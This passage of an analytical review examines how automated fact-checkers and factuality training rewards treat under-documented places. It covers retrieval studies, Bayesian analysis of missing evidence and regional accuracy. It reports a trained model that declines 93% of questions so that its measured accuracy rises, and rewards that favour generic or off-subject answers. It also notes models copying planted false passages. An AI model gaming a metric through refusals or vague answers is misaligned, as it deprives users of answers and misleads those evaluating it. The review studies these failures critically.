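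Large companies get more coverage than small ones, and American companies are large, so company size might explain these gaps. Havaldar and Santus therefore added revenue to their statistical model, and differences between the indexes remained highly significant under all four conditions. But this is a weak control for size because they ranked companies by revenue within each index, which puts the biggest fifth of Ghana's companies in the same group as the biggest fifth of the S&P 500. The analysis shows that the gaps aren't due to a company's rank within its own market, but it can't separate the effect of a company's country from the effect of its absolute size.

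### Does the right passage help most where models already know most?

Havaldar and Santus conclude that it does, and call retrieval "a conditional amplifier" that helps where models are already strong. In terms of the formula $e = w \times a \times f \times r$, they argue that $r$, the share of retrieved evidence that a model reads correctly, is also lower for under-documented subjects. This would be a serious problem, because better search couldn't fix it.

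Their tables give much weaker support for the claim than their summary does. These are the results for founding years in each model's weakest and strongest groups of markets:

| Model | Weakest, no passage | Weakest, correct passage | Strongest, no passage | Strongest, correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 21% | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
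| GPT-5 nano | 54% | 58% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 62% | 88% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 25% | 35% | 36% |

Only Sonnet 4 fits the claim. The other five models gained more in their weakest markets than in their strongest, partly because a model that already scores 99% in a market can gain at most one point there. With the passage, GPT-5 scored between 97% and 100% in every group.

Even the result for Sonnet 4 is shaky. The paper's error margins and exclusion rates imply that Sonnet 4's weakest group was Ghana's index alone, with 19 questions. The model got four right, while random guessing would get about five. Sonnet 4 should be able to copy a year from a short paragraph, so the questions or the scoring may be faulty. The researchers checked only that the right year appeared somewhere in the paragraph, where it might have been the date of an unrelated event, such as a merger.

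On questions about key people, some of the weaker markets gained the most from sources. GPT-5 mini improved by 26 points, from 67% to 93%, in a group where its score had been mid-range, and by 10 points in its strongest group. Llama 3.1 70B improved by 30 points in a group where it had answered about half the questions correctly without sources, and by 17 points in its strongest group. Ghana is missing from this comparison because none of its passages contained the right person's name.

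The paper's measure of gains also has a problem. Many first paragraphs don't contain the fact in question, and Havaldar and Santus removed those questions from the correct-passage condition but appear to have kept them in the no-passage baseline. If so, the two scores cover different questions, and companies whose first paragraph mentions the fact may be easier to answer questions about.

The results for industry add to this worry. The researchers removed no industry questions because they assumed that every first paragraph says something about what the company does. Accuracy with the passage was within one point of the baseline in every group for every model, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had plenty of room to improve. Either the passages about a company's business didn't help at all, or the baseline is mislabeled.

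The average gain also grows with the share of questions removed. For Sonnet 4, the gain was under 1 point for industry, 3 points for headquarters (30% removed), 8 for founding years (61%) and 12 for key people (86%). The order is the same for four of the other five models. Some of the apparent benefit of the passages may therefore come from removing questions.

In another table, GPT-5's overall accuracy is lower than that of the smaller GPT-5 mini, and the researchers don't explain why. Overall, the evidence shows that weaker models still do worse on under-documented markets even with a relevant passage. It doesn't show that retrieval widens the gap, and for GPT-5 the gap on founding years nearly disappeared.

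### What the first paragraph leaves out

The share of questions removed measures how often a short passage lacks a basic fact. Havaldar and Santus had to remove 73.3% of the headquarters questions about companies in Ghana's index and 18.7% of those about companies in the S&P 500. A verifier that read only the first paragraph could therefore confirm the headquarters city of about one in four Ghanaian companies and four in five American ones.

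| Index | Headquarters city missing | Founding year missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 73.3% | 38.7% |
| Australia | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| Chile | 56.5% | 76.2% |
| Mexico | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| India | 21.6% | 63.2% |
| United States (S&P 500) | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Germany | 17.1% | 41.5% |

Wealth doesn't explain this pattern very well. Australia is almost as bad as Ghana for headquarters, and India is nearly as good as the United States. Ghana also does better than the S&P 500 for founding years. Editors' habits probably matter a lot. If the first Australian articles began "is an Australian mining company" without naming a city, later ones may have copied the style.

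Each of these facts was in the box of key facts on the same Wikipedia page, and the questions came from that box. The table therefore measures what a verifier loses by reading a snippet instead of the whole page. That loss is easy to avoid, unlike the loss when nobody has published the fact.

All of these companies are also far better documented than Mamani's town. They are listed on a stock exchange, and nearly all have a Wikipedia article with an introduction.

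### Misleading and irrelevant passages

The misleading passages often turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often this happened, with each range running from the least affected group of markets to the most affected.

| Model | Industry | Founding year | Headquarters | Key people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86–95% | 76–87% | 43–89% | 15–66% |
| GPT-5 | 53–67% | 59–68% | 27–62% | 32–50% |
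| GPT-5 mini | 68–84% | 48–79% | 48–77% | 21–48% |
| GPT-5 nano | 66–84% | 31–75% | 44–67% | 19–38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63–91% | 61–93% | 63–85% | 28–45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80–94% | 52–81% | 45–80% | 27–49% |

Even GPT-5 gave up more than half of its correct answers about industry and founding years. The rates were lower for key people, probably because few first paragraphs name an executive, so there was often no false name to copy.

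Stronger background knowledge of a market did not consistently make models less likely to accept false passages. GPT-5 nano switched to a wrong founding year in 62% of cases in its weakest group and 31% in its strongest, but GPT-5's rate of switching to a wrong headquarters rose from 27% in the weakest group to 58% in the strongest. Havaldar and Santus also describe the pattern as inconsistent. A verifier's background knowledge is therefore not a dependable defence against a page with false information, even for a famous company.

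The false passages were hard to reject because the prompt told the models to use the passage if it was helpful, and the models had no way to answer that it looked wrong. Telling them to compare the passage with what they already know might lower the rates considerably. The passages were also artificial, and real errors or pages planted to deceive could be harder to spot than a claim that Apple is a drug company.

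In many products, the developer wants the model to copy its sources. A chatbot that answers from a company's own documents should follow them even when they conflict with its training data. A filter that only checks whether answers match their sources would pass any error copied from them.

The models differed much more clearly when given irrelevant passages. On founding years, GPT-5 then abandoned at most 2% of its correct answers in any group, while Sonnet 4 abandoned between 64% and 80%. Sonnet 4 apparently took dates from paragraphs about different companies. One possible reason is that the GPT-5 models reason before they answer, whereas Sonnet 4 and the Llama models probably answered immediately.

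This matters for small places because searches for them often return pages about something else. If Mamani's town shares its name with a larger one elsewhere, a verifier that behaves like Sonnet 4 in this test could mistake the other town's mayor for hers and mark the true claim as false.

### Giving the model a whole page

ListQA tests more cleanly whether models can use a good source. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked nine models the same questions again, this time giving them the Wikipedia page each question was based on. The researchers found the page for 98% of the questions and kept the other 2% in the results.

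| Model | Score without the page | Score with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 75.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | 37.6% |

Gemma 4 31B did much worse than GPT-5.4 mini without the page but better with it. Stored knowledge and reading ability are therefore partly separate, which counts against the idea that retrieval mainly helps where knowledge is already strong. However, this comparison is between models, and the paper doesn't break down the scores with the page by continent, so each model could still read pages about some regions less well than others.

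The smallest models missed more than half of the answer even when given the page. Developers often choose small models for verification because it takes many calls, but the savings may not be worthwhile for obscure subjects.

### Search and cultural knowledge

In practice a model has to find the page as well as read it. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney et al., 2025) measured how much a real search engine helps a model answer questions about everyday life in ten countries. It compared three versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash: one on its own, one connected to Google Search, and one that searched a fixed collection of texts about world cultures.

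On questions about Ethiopia, search raised accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. One question was about the country's most popular sports team, and the options included "coffee" and "real madrid". Without search, Gemini chose Real Madrid, presumably because the club appears so often in its training data. With search, it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee.

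Even in its best configuration, the fixed collection raised accuracy on Ethiopia only to 62.9%. It drew on four large datasets but lacked many relevant facts, and in two of those datasets 19% and 25% of the entries were about the United States. The web is also biased towards Western sources, but it is so much bigger that it is more likely to contain a given fact about Ethiopia. This is a good reason to let verifiers search the open web when the subject is a country that curated collections cover poorly.

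Having more facts available didn't noticeably improve longer answers. The team asked Gemini for short stories set in each country and had nine people from each culture rate how well informed the stories were. Neither search nor the fixed collection significantly changed the ratings. Search sometimes caused Gemini to summarize what a story might contain instead of telling it, which lowered its ratings, so the test may understate how much the added information helped.

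Search also made one kind of error more common. In another test, the researchers described a person with a stereotype, such as "a fighter", and asked for the person's nationality. The description does not reveal this, so the only correct response was to mark the question as unsure. Gemini usually did so without search, but with search it chose the stereotyped country considerably more often. Many web pages link nationalities with character traits, and the model apparently treated them as evidence.

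## What a verifier concludes when it finds no evidence

For many true claims about a small town, a search returns no page that confirms them. The verifier must still judge each claim, and its verdict depends on what it assumes about unrecorded facts.

### Closed and open worlds

Database theory distinguishes two assumptions about missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database doesn't contain is false. If an airline's timetable lists no flight from Lima to Cusco at 3 a.m., there is no such flight. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open, so a doctor still has to ask about allergies if a new patient's file mentions none.

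A verifier with only two labels, such as FActScore, in effect makes the closed-world assumption that a claim is false if no evidence for it is found. This assumption is safe only when somebody records every fact of the relevant kind, and nobody does that for the web.

Some parts of the web are complete, however. The Nobel Prize organisation lists every winner, so a verifier that doesn't find Rosa Mamani on the list can conclude that she has never won. An election authority's full results would let it check claims about mayors in the same way. A verifier can also refute a claim from a single page if the fact can have only one value. A town has one mayor at a time, so an up-to-date page that names somebody else contradicts the claim that Mamani is mayor. But a page that calls her a former teacher doesn't contradict the claim that she used to be a nurse, since she may have been both.

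### When silence counts as evidence

An empty search is evidence against a claim to the extent that the search would have found something if the claim were true. Suppose a chatbot states that an airliner crashed in Mamani's town last year and killed 200 people. Newspapers worldwide would have covered the crash, so an empty search makes the claim almost certainly false. If the chatbot states that Mamani used to be a nurse, an empty search means very little, because the search would probably have found nothing even if she had been one.

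Let $p$ be the share of claims that are true, $s$ the support rate and $f$ the false support rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of "not supported" claims that are in fact true is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{not supported}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In an invented example, a chatbot makes 1,000 claims about a well-documented city and 1,000 about a small town, and 900 of each are true. The verifier wrongly supports 5% of the false claims in both cases. For the city, it supports 95% of the true claims, so it rejects 45 true claims and 95 false ones, and 32% of the rejected claims are true. For the town, it supports only 40% of the true claims. This could happen if the web covers half of them, the search finds 80% of the pages that exist, and the model reads those pages correctly. The verifier then rejects 540 true claims and 95 false ones, so 85% of the rejected claims are true, and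 an editor who deleted them all would remove mostly accurate information about the town.

Models also tend to be less accurate about such places, which brings the share of rejected claims that are true back down. If only 600 of the 1,000 claims about the town are true, that share is 49%.

A false support rate of 5% is far better than the verifiers in the earlier comparison managed. Surprisingly, this needn't change what a rejection means. As before, let $e$ be the chance that the verifier finds and correctly reads evidence for a true claim, and $u$ the share of claims without evidence that it passes anyway, so that $s = e + (1-e)u$. If $u$ is the same for false claims, and the verifier never finds apparent evidence for one, then $f = u$ and

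$$\frac{1-s}{1-f} = \frac{(1-e)(1-u)}{1-u} = 1-e$$

A rejection multiplies the odds that a claim is true by this ratio, which doesn't depend on $u$. If $e$ is 0.25 and the starting odds are 9 to 1, the odds after a rejection are 6.75 to 1, so 87% of rejected claims are true. A lenient verifier rejects fewer claims than a strict one, but its rejections are equally informative.

Adding a second source raises $e$ only if it covers claims the first does not. Two sources with 40% coverage each reach 64% together if they are independent, but stay at 40% if they cover the same claims. With the 80% chance of finding a page, perfect reading and the 5% false support rate unchanged, the verifier supports 51% of the true claims with independent sources and 32% with identical ones. But the share of rejected claims that are true falls only from 87% to 82%, so even with a good second source, the verifier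 has little reason to treat a lack of evidence as refutation.

### A million articles written from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) measured how often a check finds no evidence. They had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. The model started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote an article on each suitable subject linked from the articles it had already written. They drew 1,000 of the articles at random, extracted up to ten claims from each, and had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare the claims with Wikipedia's article on the same subject.

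Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects. For the 567 subjects it did cover, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unverifiable. A verifier that could only label claims "supported" or "unsupported" would have marked nearly a third of them unsupported, although Wikipedia contradicted only about one in 26 of those.

These figures depend on an instruction that Saeed and Razniewski gave the judge: "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." The judge could mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with it. For example, evidence that a school dates from 1850 refutes the claim that it dates from 1920, but if the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris, the verdict is "insufficient". A program also searched the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and, where it found one, changed the verdict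 from "refuted" to "insufficient". This affected 2.3% of the initial refutations.

The judge probably still labelled some claims as refuted when the evidence didn't address them. In a sample of 99 verdicts, it labelled 33 claims as refuted, while a human expert who read the same evidence counted 24.

The share of unverifiable claims rose from 14.4% for subjects two links from Bush, the starting point, to 43.0% for subjects six links away. Over the same distance, Wikipedia's coverage of the subjects fell from 92% to 51%, while the refuted share of claims stayed at about 1%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the increase comes from poorer coverage, and that the model isn't making more false statements about obscure subjects.

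That conclusion goes further than the data, which don't show whether the unverifiable claims were true. On the 567 subjects, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68%, if all the unverifiable claims are false, to 99%, if they are all true. Other tests have found that models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page, so one would expect errors to increase with distance. If they did, and the refuted share stayed flat, many false claims must also have been labeled unverifiable, because a short article contains little that could contradict them.

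A comparison between two topics shows how coverage can affect a score. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote articles about the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia covered 83% of the subjects on civil rights and 70% of those on colonisation. Where it had an article, it refuted 2.3% of the claims on both topics but left 17.4% unverifiable on civil rights and 24.8% on colonisation. If a verifier had only two labels and counted unverifiable claims as wrong, the model would appear to get 20% of its claims wrong on civil rights and 27% on colonisation. The whole difference would come from the unverifiable claims.

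For subjects that Wikipedia lacks, Saeed and Razniewski searched the web but let the program read full pages only from sites with a quality score of at least 60 out of 100. They gave scores to 133 sites, mostly American and European, including 100 for *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and 93 for the BBC. Unlisted sites ending in ".edu", ".gov" or ".org" received 70, and all other unlisted sites received 35. The regional newspaper that reported Mamani's election would score 35, and so, presumably, would a municipal website ending in ".gob", the usual form in much of Latin America. The filter keeps out a lot of junk, but it also keeps out unlisted local news sites.

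Of the 433 missing subjects, 311 had usable web evidence, which supported 57.6% of the claims and left 41.8% unverifiable. The search used only the subject's name as a query and tried at most three pages. Even for 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, this web check left 23.0% of the claims unverifiable, compared with 13.3% when the judge read Wikipedia. Some of the claims marked "insufficient" therefore had evidence that a more specific search could have found.

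### The cost of a third label

A third label prevents a verifier from calling a true claim false merely because nobody wrote it down. But false claims about under-documented places also receive that label. To continue the invented example, suppose the verifier refutes 85% of the false claims about the city but only 30% of those about the town, where fewer pages exist to contradict them:

| Claims | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
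|---|---|---|---|
| City, 900 true | 855 | 0 | 45 |
| City, 100 false | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Town, 900 true | 360 | 0 | 540 |
| Town, 100 false | 5 | 30 | 65 |

A filter that passes claims labeled "insufficient" would let through 70 of the 100 false claims about the town, while one that blocks them would also block 540 of the 900 true claims. The label shows where the verifier lacks evidence, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the 605 claims that receive it.

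Many systems use the third label internally and then discard it. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) breaks a complicated sentence into pairs of linked entities, such as a person and a place. If there is too little evidence about some of the pairs, it writes a new claim about them and searches again. This is sensible because a missing page may only mean that the first query was poor. For the main evaluation, however, *ElementCheck* merges the labels into "supported" and "not supported", so a claim that stays unresolved after the second search counts the same as a refuted one.

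*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels, including separate ones for "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information", and specifies that "not enough information" doesn't imply that a claim is false. But the verifier had few examples from which to learn this. Only 282 of its 4,361 worked examples were labelled "not enough information", as were 556 of the 7,483 claims in its later reinforcement learning, and all of them came from one of the three source datasets.

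OpenFC's search tool also removes any page whose publication date it can't determine, to keep out evidence published after the claim. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a municipal page that lists past mayors may well have no date. If that page is the only evidence, the tool removes it while the dataset still labels the claim "supported". During reinforcement learning, the model would then get no reward for honestly reporting that it found no evidence, and would do better by guessing.

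A verifier can have a label for insufficient evidence but almost never assign it because of how it combines its ratings. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested an older kind of verifier, which rates each retrieved sentence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral. When combining the ratings, the verifier compared only support with contradiction. For one medical claim, "neutral" accounted for 97% of the probability, but the remaining 3% leaned slightly towards support, so the verdict was "support". The verifier labelled 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence as either supported or contradicted. On the dataset those claims came from, its accuracy was 27%, compared with 79% to 84% for three language models.

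### Whether models admit that evidence is missing

Language models can use the third label, but they don't always do so when they should. To help test this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to give a plausible and definite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An outdated page that names Mamani's predecessor as mayor is therefore sufficient for the question of who is mayor. A page about a mayor of "San Pedro" is insufficient if nothing shows which of the many towns called San Pedro it means.

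They had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, after finding that it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then compared how models behaved with sufficient and insufficient documents. Models declined less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is appropriate, because the documents answered many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

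Making models decline whenever the documents fall short would have a drawback too, because models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly by remembering the answer, filling a gap in the documents or guessing well. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points.

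Newer models still have this problem. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how often models declined questions that the available documents couldn't answer:

| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43% | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2% | 60% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 88% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 71% | 67% |

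Here models were more likely to decline when given documents, apparently the opposite of the earlier result. But the measures differ, because Joren and colleagues counted refusals across all questions, including those the documents answered.

Every model in the table declined to answer less often when it searched more, probably because each search adds nearly relevant pages, and with enough of them a model finds something that looks like an answer. With repeated searches, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on answerable questions rose by only 3 points, while its rate of correct refusals fell by almost 18. Agentic verifiers may have the same problem, since they can keep searching until they find something that looks like evidence.

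Some of the refusals amounted to closed-world reasoning. Without documents, 32% of the responses to unanswerable questions denied the question's premise. For example, a model asked who opened the clinic in Mamani's town might reply that the town had no clinic. With documents, the share fell to 14% after one search and 18% after repeated searches. Some models could answer up to a fifth of these questions correctly from memory, so the questions evidently had answers, and many of the denials were presumably false.

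### Nothing found, or something nearby

The most informative test for under-documented places varies how close the available pages come to the claim. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, using 65 claims about Wikipedia subjects. The correct label for every claim was "not enough information". They first used tiny collections of documents. When a collection had nothing about the claim's subject, the model labeled 38 of 39 claims correctly. When the collection contained evidence for a closely related claim, the model labeled only 11 of 26 correctly.

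When the verifier was then allowed to search all of Wikipedia, it labelled only 14 of the 65 claims correctly, and 48 of its 51 errors were decisive verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those 48 may have been right, because Wikipedia is large enough to contain evidence that the people who labelled the claims overlooked. Even so, the model could recognise when it had no evidence, but often failed to recognise when its evidence was incomplete.

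A verifier may therefore be more reliable about a town with no web presence than about one with a stub article and a few pages on places with the same name. It correctly reports that it found nothing about the first town, but for the second it may read a page about the district's clinic and declare the claim about Mamani's clinic false.

Verifiers were much less likely to reach a decision from unrelated pages. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), the same team gave several verifiers only passages written for other claims. The verifiers still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims, sometimes perhaps from memory.

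In a study by Setiawan, reviewed in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), explicitly instructing small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

The opposite error is also common. When Pavlíček's team gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, the models labeled between 8% and 38% of them "not enough information". Larger models weren't consistently better. In the second study, where the annotated evidence was always present, a 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly, mainly because it declined far more often.

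Software around the model can also cause such errors. In the first study, the verifier returned "not enough information" for 33 claims even though it had received all the evidence that the annotators relied on. The model itself declined to decide in 15 cases. In the other 18, it reached a verdict, but a rule meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it. One rule, for example, required extra checks on claims that reported someone's words. It misread "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states", a claim about Nigeria, so it treated the claim as a quotation and threw out a correct verdict. A count of "not enough information" verdicts therefore does not directly measure what the web lacks.

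Ordinary accuracy figures can hide both kinds of error. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that most of its test claims had sufficient evidence available. Models could score well by giving a truth verdict on about 90% of the claims, even though they often failed to abstain when evidence was missing. A benchmark with more claims from under-documented places would reveal this failure.

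### What the verdict teaches the next model

When developers use a verifier's scores as a training reward, the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers, and those scores depend on what evidence the verifier could find.

The simplest scheme gives 1 point for each supported claim, −1 for each unsupported claim and 0 for leaving a claim out. If the verifier finds support for a true claim with probability $s$, that claim earns $s - (1-s) = 2s - 1$ points on average. With the support rates from the invented example, that is 0.9 for the city and −0.2 for the town, so the model scores higher on average by leaving out claims about the town, even true ones.

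More confidence doesn't help. If the model is right with probability $q$, the claim earns

$$2\,[\,qs + (1-q)f\,] - 1$$

For the city, with $s$ at 0.95 and $f$ at 0.05, this is positive when $q$ is above 0.5, so claims that are more likely true than false earn points on average. For the town, with $s$ at 0.40, it is negative even when $q$ is 1, so a specific claim such as "Rosa Mamani has been mayor since 2023" loses points on average. A vague statement such as "The town has a mayor and a council" does better than silence, because it is easy to support from general sources and earns nearly a full point.

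Giving "insufficient" claims 0 points instead of −1 removes the penalty for true claims that the verifier can't confirm, but it also reduces the penalty for false ones. If the verifier supports 5% of the false claims about a place and refutes another 5%, those false claims average 0 points. Training with this scoring would not discourage a model from making up details about places where the verifier can rarely contradict it.

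### How published rewards treat missing evidence

Developers have proposed many rewards for factual accuracy, and they treat missing evidence very differently. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt and compared five training methods. FLAME, one of the five, ranks answers to factual questions by the share of their claims that a source supports. FactGRPO, from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims, then adds a small bonus for relevance.

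Three other papers describe variants. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tests an all-or-nothing reward, which gives an answer 1 point if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory and 0 otherwise. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed amount for every claim, correct or not. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with Binary RAR, a reward based only on whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents.

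| Reward | What it scores | Effect of a true claim when no evidence turns up |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Share of claims supported | Lowers the score |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1), plus relevance | Lowers the score |
| All-or-nothing | Whether every sentence passes | Reduces the score to 0 |
| Fixed cost per claim | Correct claims minus a cost for each claim | Depends on how the verifier labels it |
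| Binary RAR | Whether the answer contradicts the documents | None |

The all-or-nothing reward is harshest on answers about under-documented subjects. Suppose an answer makes five true claims in separate sentences, and the verifier finds support for each one independently. The answer passes 77% of the time if the support rate is 0.95, but only 1% of the time if it is 0.40. *From Refuse to Richness* points out that this reward also gives no credit for covering more of what the user asked, and it tests alternatives that do.

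FactGRPO's main term has a subtler effect. Write $S$ for the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ for the total. Adding a true claim with support rate $s$ raises the expected score only if

$$\frac{S+s}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

If an answer has eight supported claims out of nine, adding another claim raises its expected score only if the verifier has more than a 0.8 chance of marking that claim as supported. A true claim about the city, with a 0.95 chance, raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.81, while a true claim about the town, with a 0.40 chance, lowers it to 0.76. The better documented the rest of the answer is, the more a true detail about the town lowers the score.

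Suppose the scoring instead subtracts a fixed deduction for every claim. If the verifier labels claims without evidence as incorrect, a true claim earns $s$ minus the deduction. A deduction of 0.5 would give the same incentives as the scheme with 1 and −1 points, but with any deduction below 0.4, the true claim about the town would still be worth making. Binary RAR never punishes a claim, whether true or invented, just because the web has no evidence about it.

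*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids retrieval during training and instead rewards a model for keeping to facts that its base version already knew and the developers had verified. Gaps in search results then can't affect the reward directly, but they could still affect which facts the developers were able to verify beforehand.

The choice of source can greatly change these rewards. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and the untrained model's average share of supported claims fell from 35% to 14%. Everyone in this comparison had a Wikipedia article, so the gap would presumably be wider for people like Mamani.

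Reading errors reduce the reward further. Two of the researchers independently reviewed a sample of VeriScore's verdicts. Of the rejected claims on which both reviewers agreed, 35% were supported by evidence VeriScore had already retrieved.

### Refusals and generic answers

None of these papers reports whether its reward changed answers about some regions more than others, so the regional effect is a prediction from the arithmetic. The closest evidence concerns refusals and little-known people.

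KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An answer that is right with probability $p$ scores $3p - 1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. This part of the reward compares answers with a key, so it doesn't penalise a correct answer because few web pages support it. But if a model is less often right about under-documented places, it will learn to decline more questions about them.

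Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 short factual questions. It declined 93% of them and answered two correctly, while the model it was trained from declined 10% and answered nine correctly. Reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training, because the metric excluded declined questions.

FactGRPO's reward favours generic answers over refusals. When Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained with it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The main part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. Asked about Kubota Beisen, a Japanese artist, the model wrote about Japanese art of the period and scored 0.74. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, from New Zealand, it wrote about the famous soprano Kiri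 Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. The relevance bonus could add at most 0.1, so it would hardly have changed the ranking.

These examples show that drifting from an obscure subject to a well-documented one raises the reward, but not that training caused the drift. About two fifths of the long answers from each method that produced them contained supported but irrelevant claims, whatever the method's reward. Amatya and colleagues also trained the FactGRPO model for only about a tenth of the published number of steps, and its reward hardly rose during training.

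## How accurate automated fact-checking is across regions and languages

Filters, scores and training rewards based on a verifier's verdicts are less reliable for any region or language where those verdicts are less accurate. To measure this, researchers need claims whose truth they already know, and the most convenient source is the work of professional fact-checkers. Several teams have sorted such claims by region or language and measured how well models judge them.

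### Six hundred statements from six regions

The most direct test is *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), by Bruno Coelho and colleagues at New York University. It uses 600 statements, 100 each from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, Asia-Pacific, Europe and North America. The team built on *Global-Liar* (2024), a dataset meant to be less centred on the West, and replaced 48 articles that had gone offline or were too short. They count the first three regions as the Global South and the other three as the Global North, although Asia-Pacific includes countries from both.

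Half of the statements are true and half are false. The false ones come from AFP FactCheck, the fact-checking service of the French news agency, and the true ones from leading news outlets in each region. Each statement is a single sentence from the upper half of an article, often the headline.

Three models from 2024 rated each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", without giving reasons. They did this first using only what they had learned in training, then with a Wikipedia lookup tool, and finally with the article the statement came from.

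When given the article, every model was 97% to 100% accurate in every region. This was a very easy reading task, because each true statement appeared in the article and the article for each false statement was AFP's own debunking of it. Still, the result shows that region hardly matters once the model has a page that settles the claim.

Accuracy in the other two set-ups was lower and much less even:

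| Region | GPT-4o, no sources | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no sources | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | Llama 3.3, no sources | Llama 3.3, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43% | 19% | 66% | 24% | 67% | 58% |
| Latin America | 60% | 25% | 82% | 40% | 83% | 82% |
| Middle East | 63% | 26% | 85% | 38% | 76% | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 73% | 42% | 87% | 46% | 84% | 85% |
| Europe | 76% | 33% | 92% | 69% | 87% | 87% |
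| North America | 75% | 52% | 97% | 74% | 96% | 93% |

Africa ranks last in every column. The scores without sources may overstate the models' ability, since all the statements predate the models' training cutoffs and the models may have read the articles. Style could also reveal whether some statements are true, because the false ones are rumours that a fact-checker picked out and the true ones are newspaper sentences.

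The Wikipedia tool could fetch a page by its subject's name or a section by its heading, but it couldn't search for words inside pages. In the paper's example, GPT-4o checks a rumour that Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of "rich Africans". It first tries to fetch the sections "Controversies" and then "Racism and xenophobia" from Putin's page, but neither exists. It then reads "Public image" and answers "false". The verdict is correct, but the model probably based it more on what seemed plausible than on anything on the page.

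### Did Wikipedia widen the gap?

Coelho and colleagues conclude that access to Wikipedia widened the gap between North and South. In percentage points, the gap clearly widened only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 14.3 to 29.0. Llama 3.3's gap rose from 13.7 to 16.3, but with 300 statements on each side, that increase could be due to chance. GPT-4o's gap barely changed, from 19.4 to 19.0.

Without sources, GPT-4o judged 1.35 times as many Northern statements correctly as Southern ones, and with Wikipedia 1.8 times as many. The ratio rose only because accuracy started lower in the South and fell by about 32 percentage points in both regions, so the gap in percentage points barely changed. The paper's regression doesn't show whether the effect of the set-up depends on region, because it estimates the two effects separately and has no interaction term.

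The paper counts "unclear" as a wrong answer, even where Wikipedia has nothing on the subject and "unclear" is the justified verdict. The next table therefore separates "unclear" answers from definite but wrong ones.

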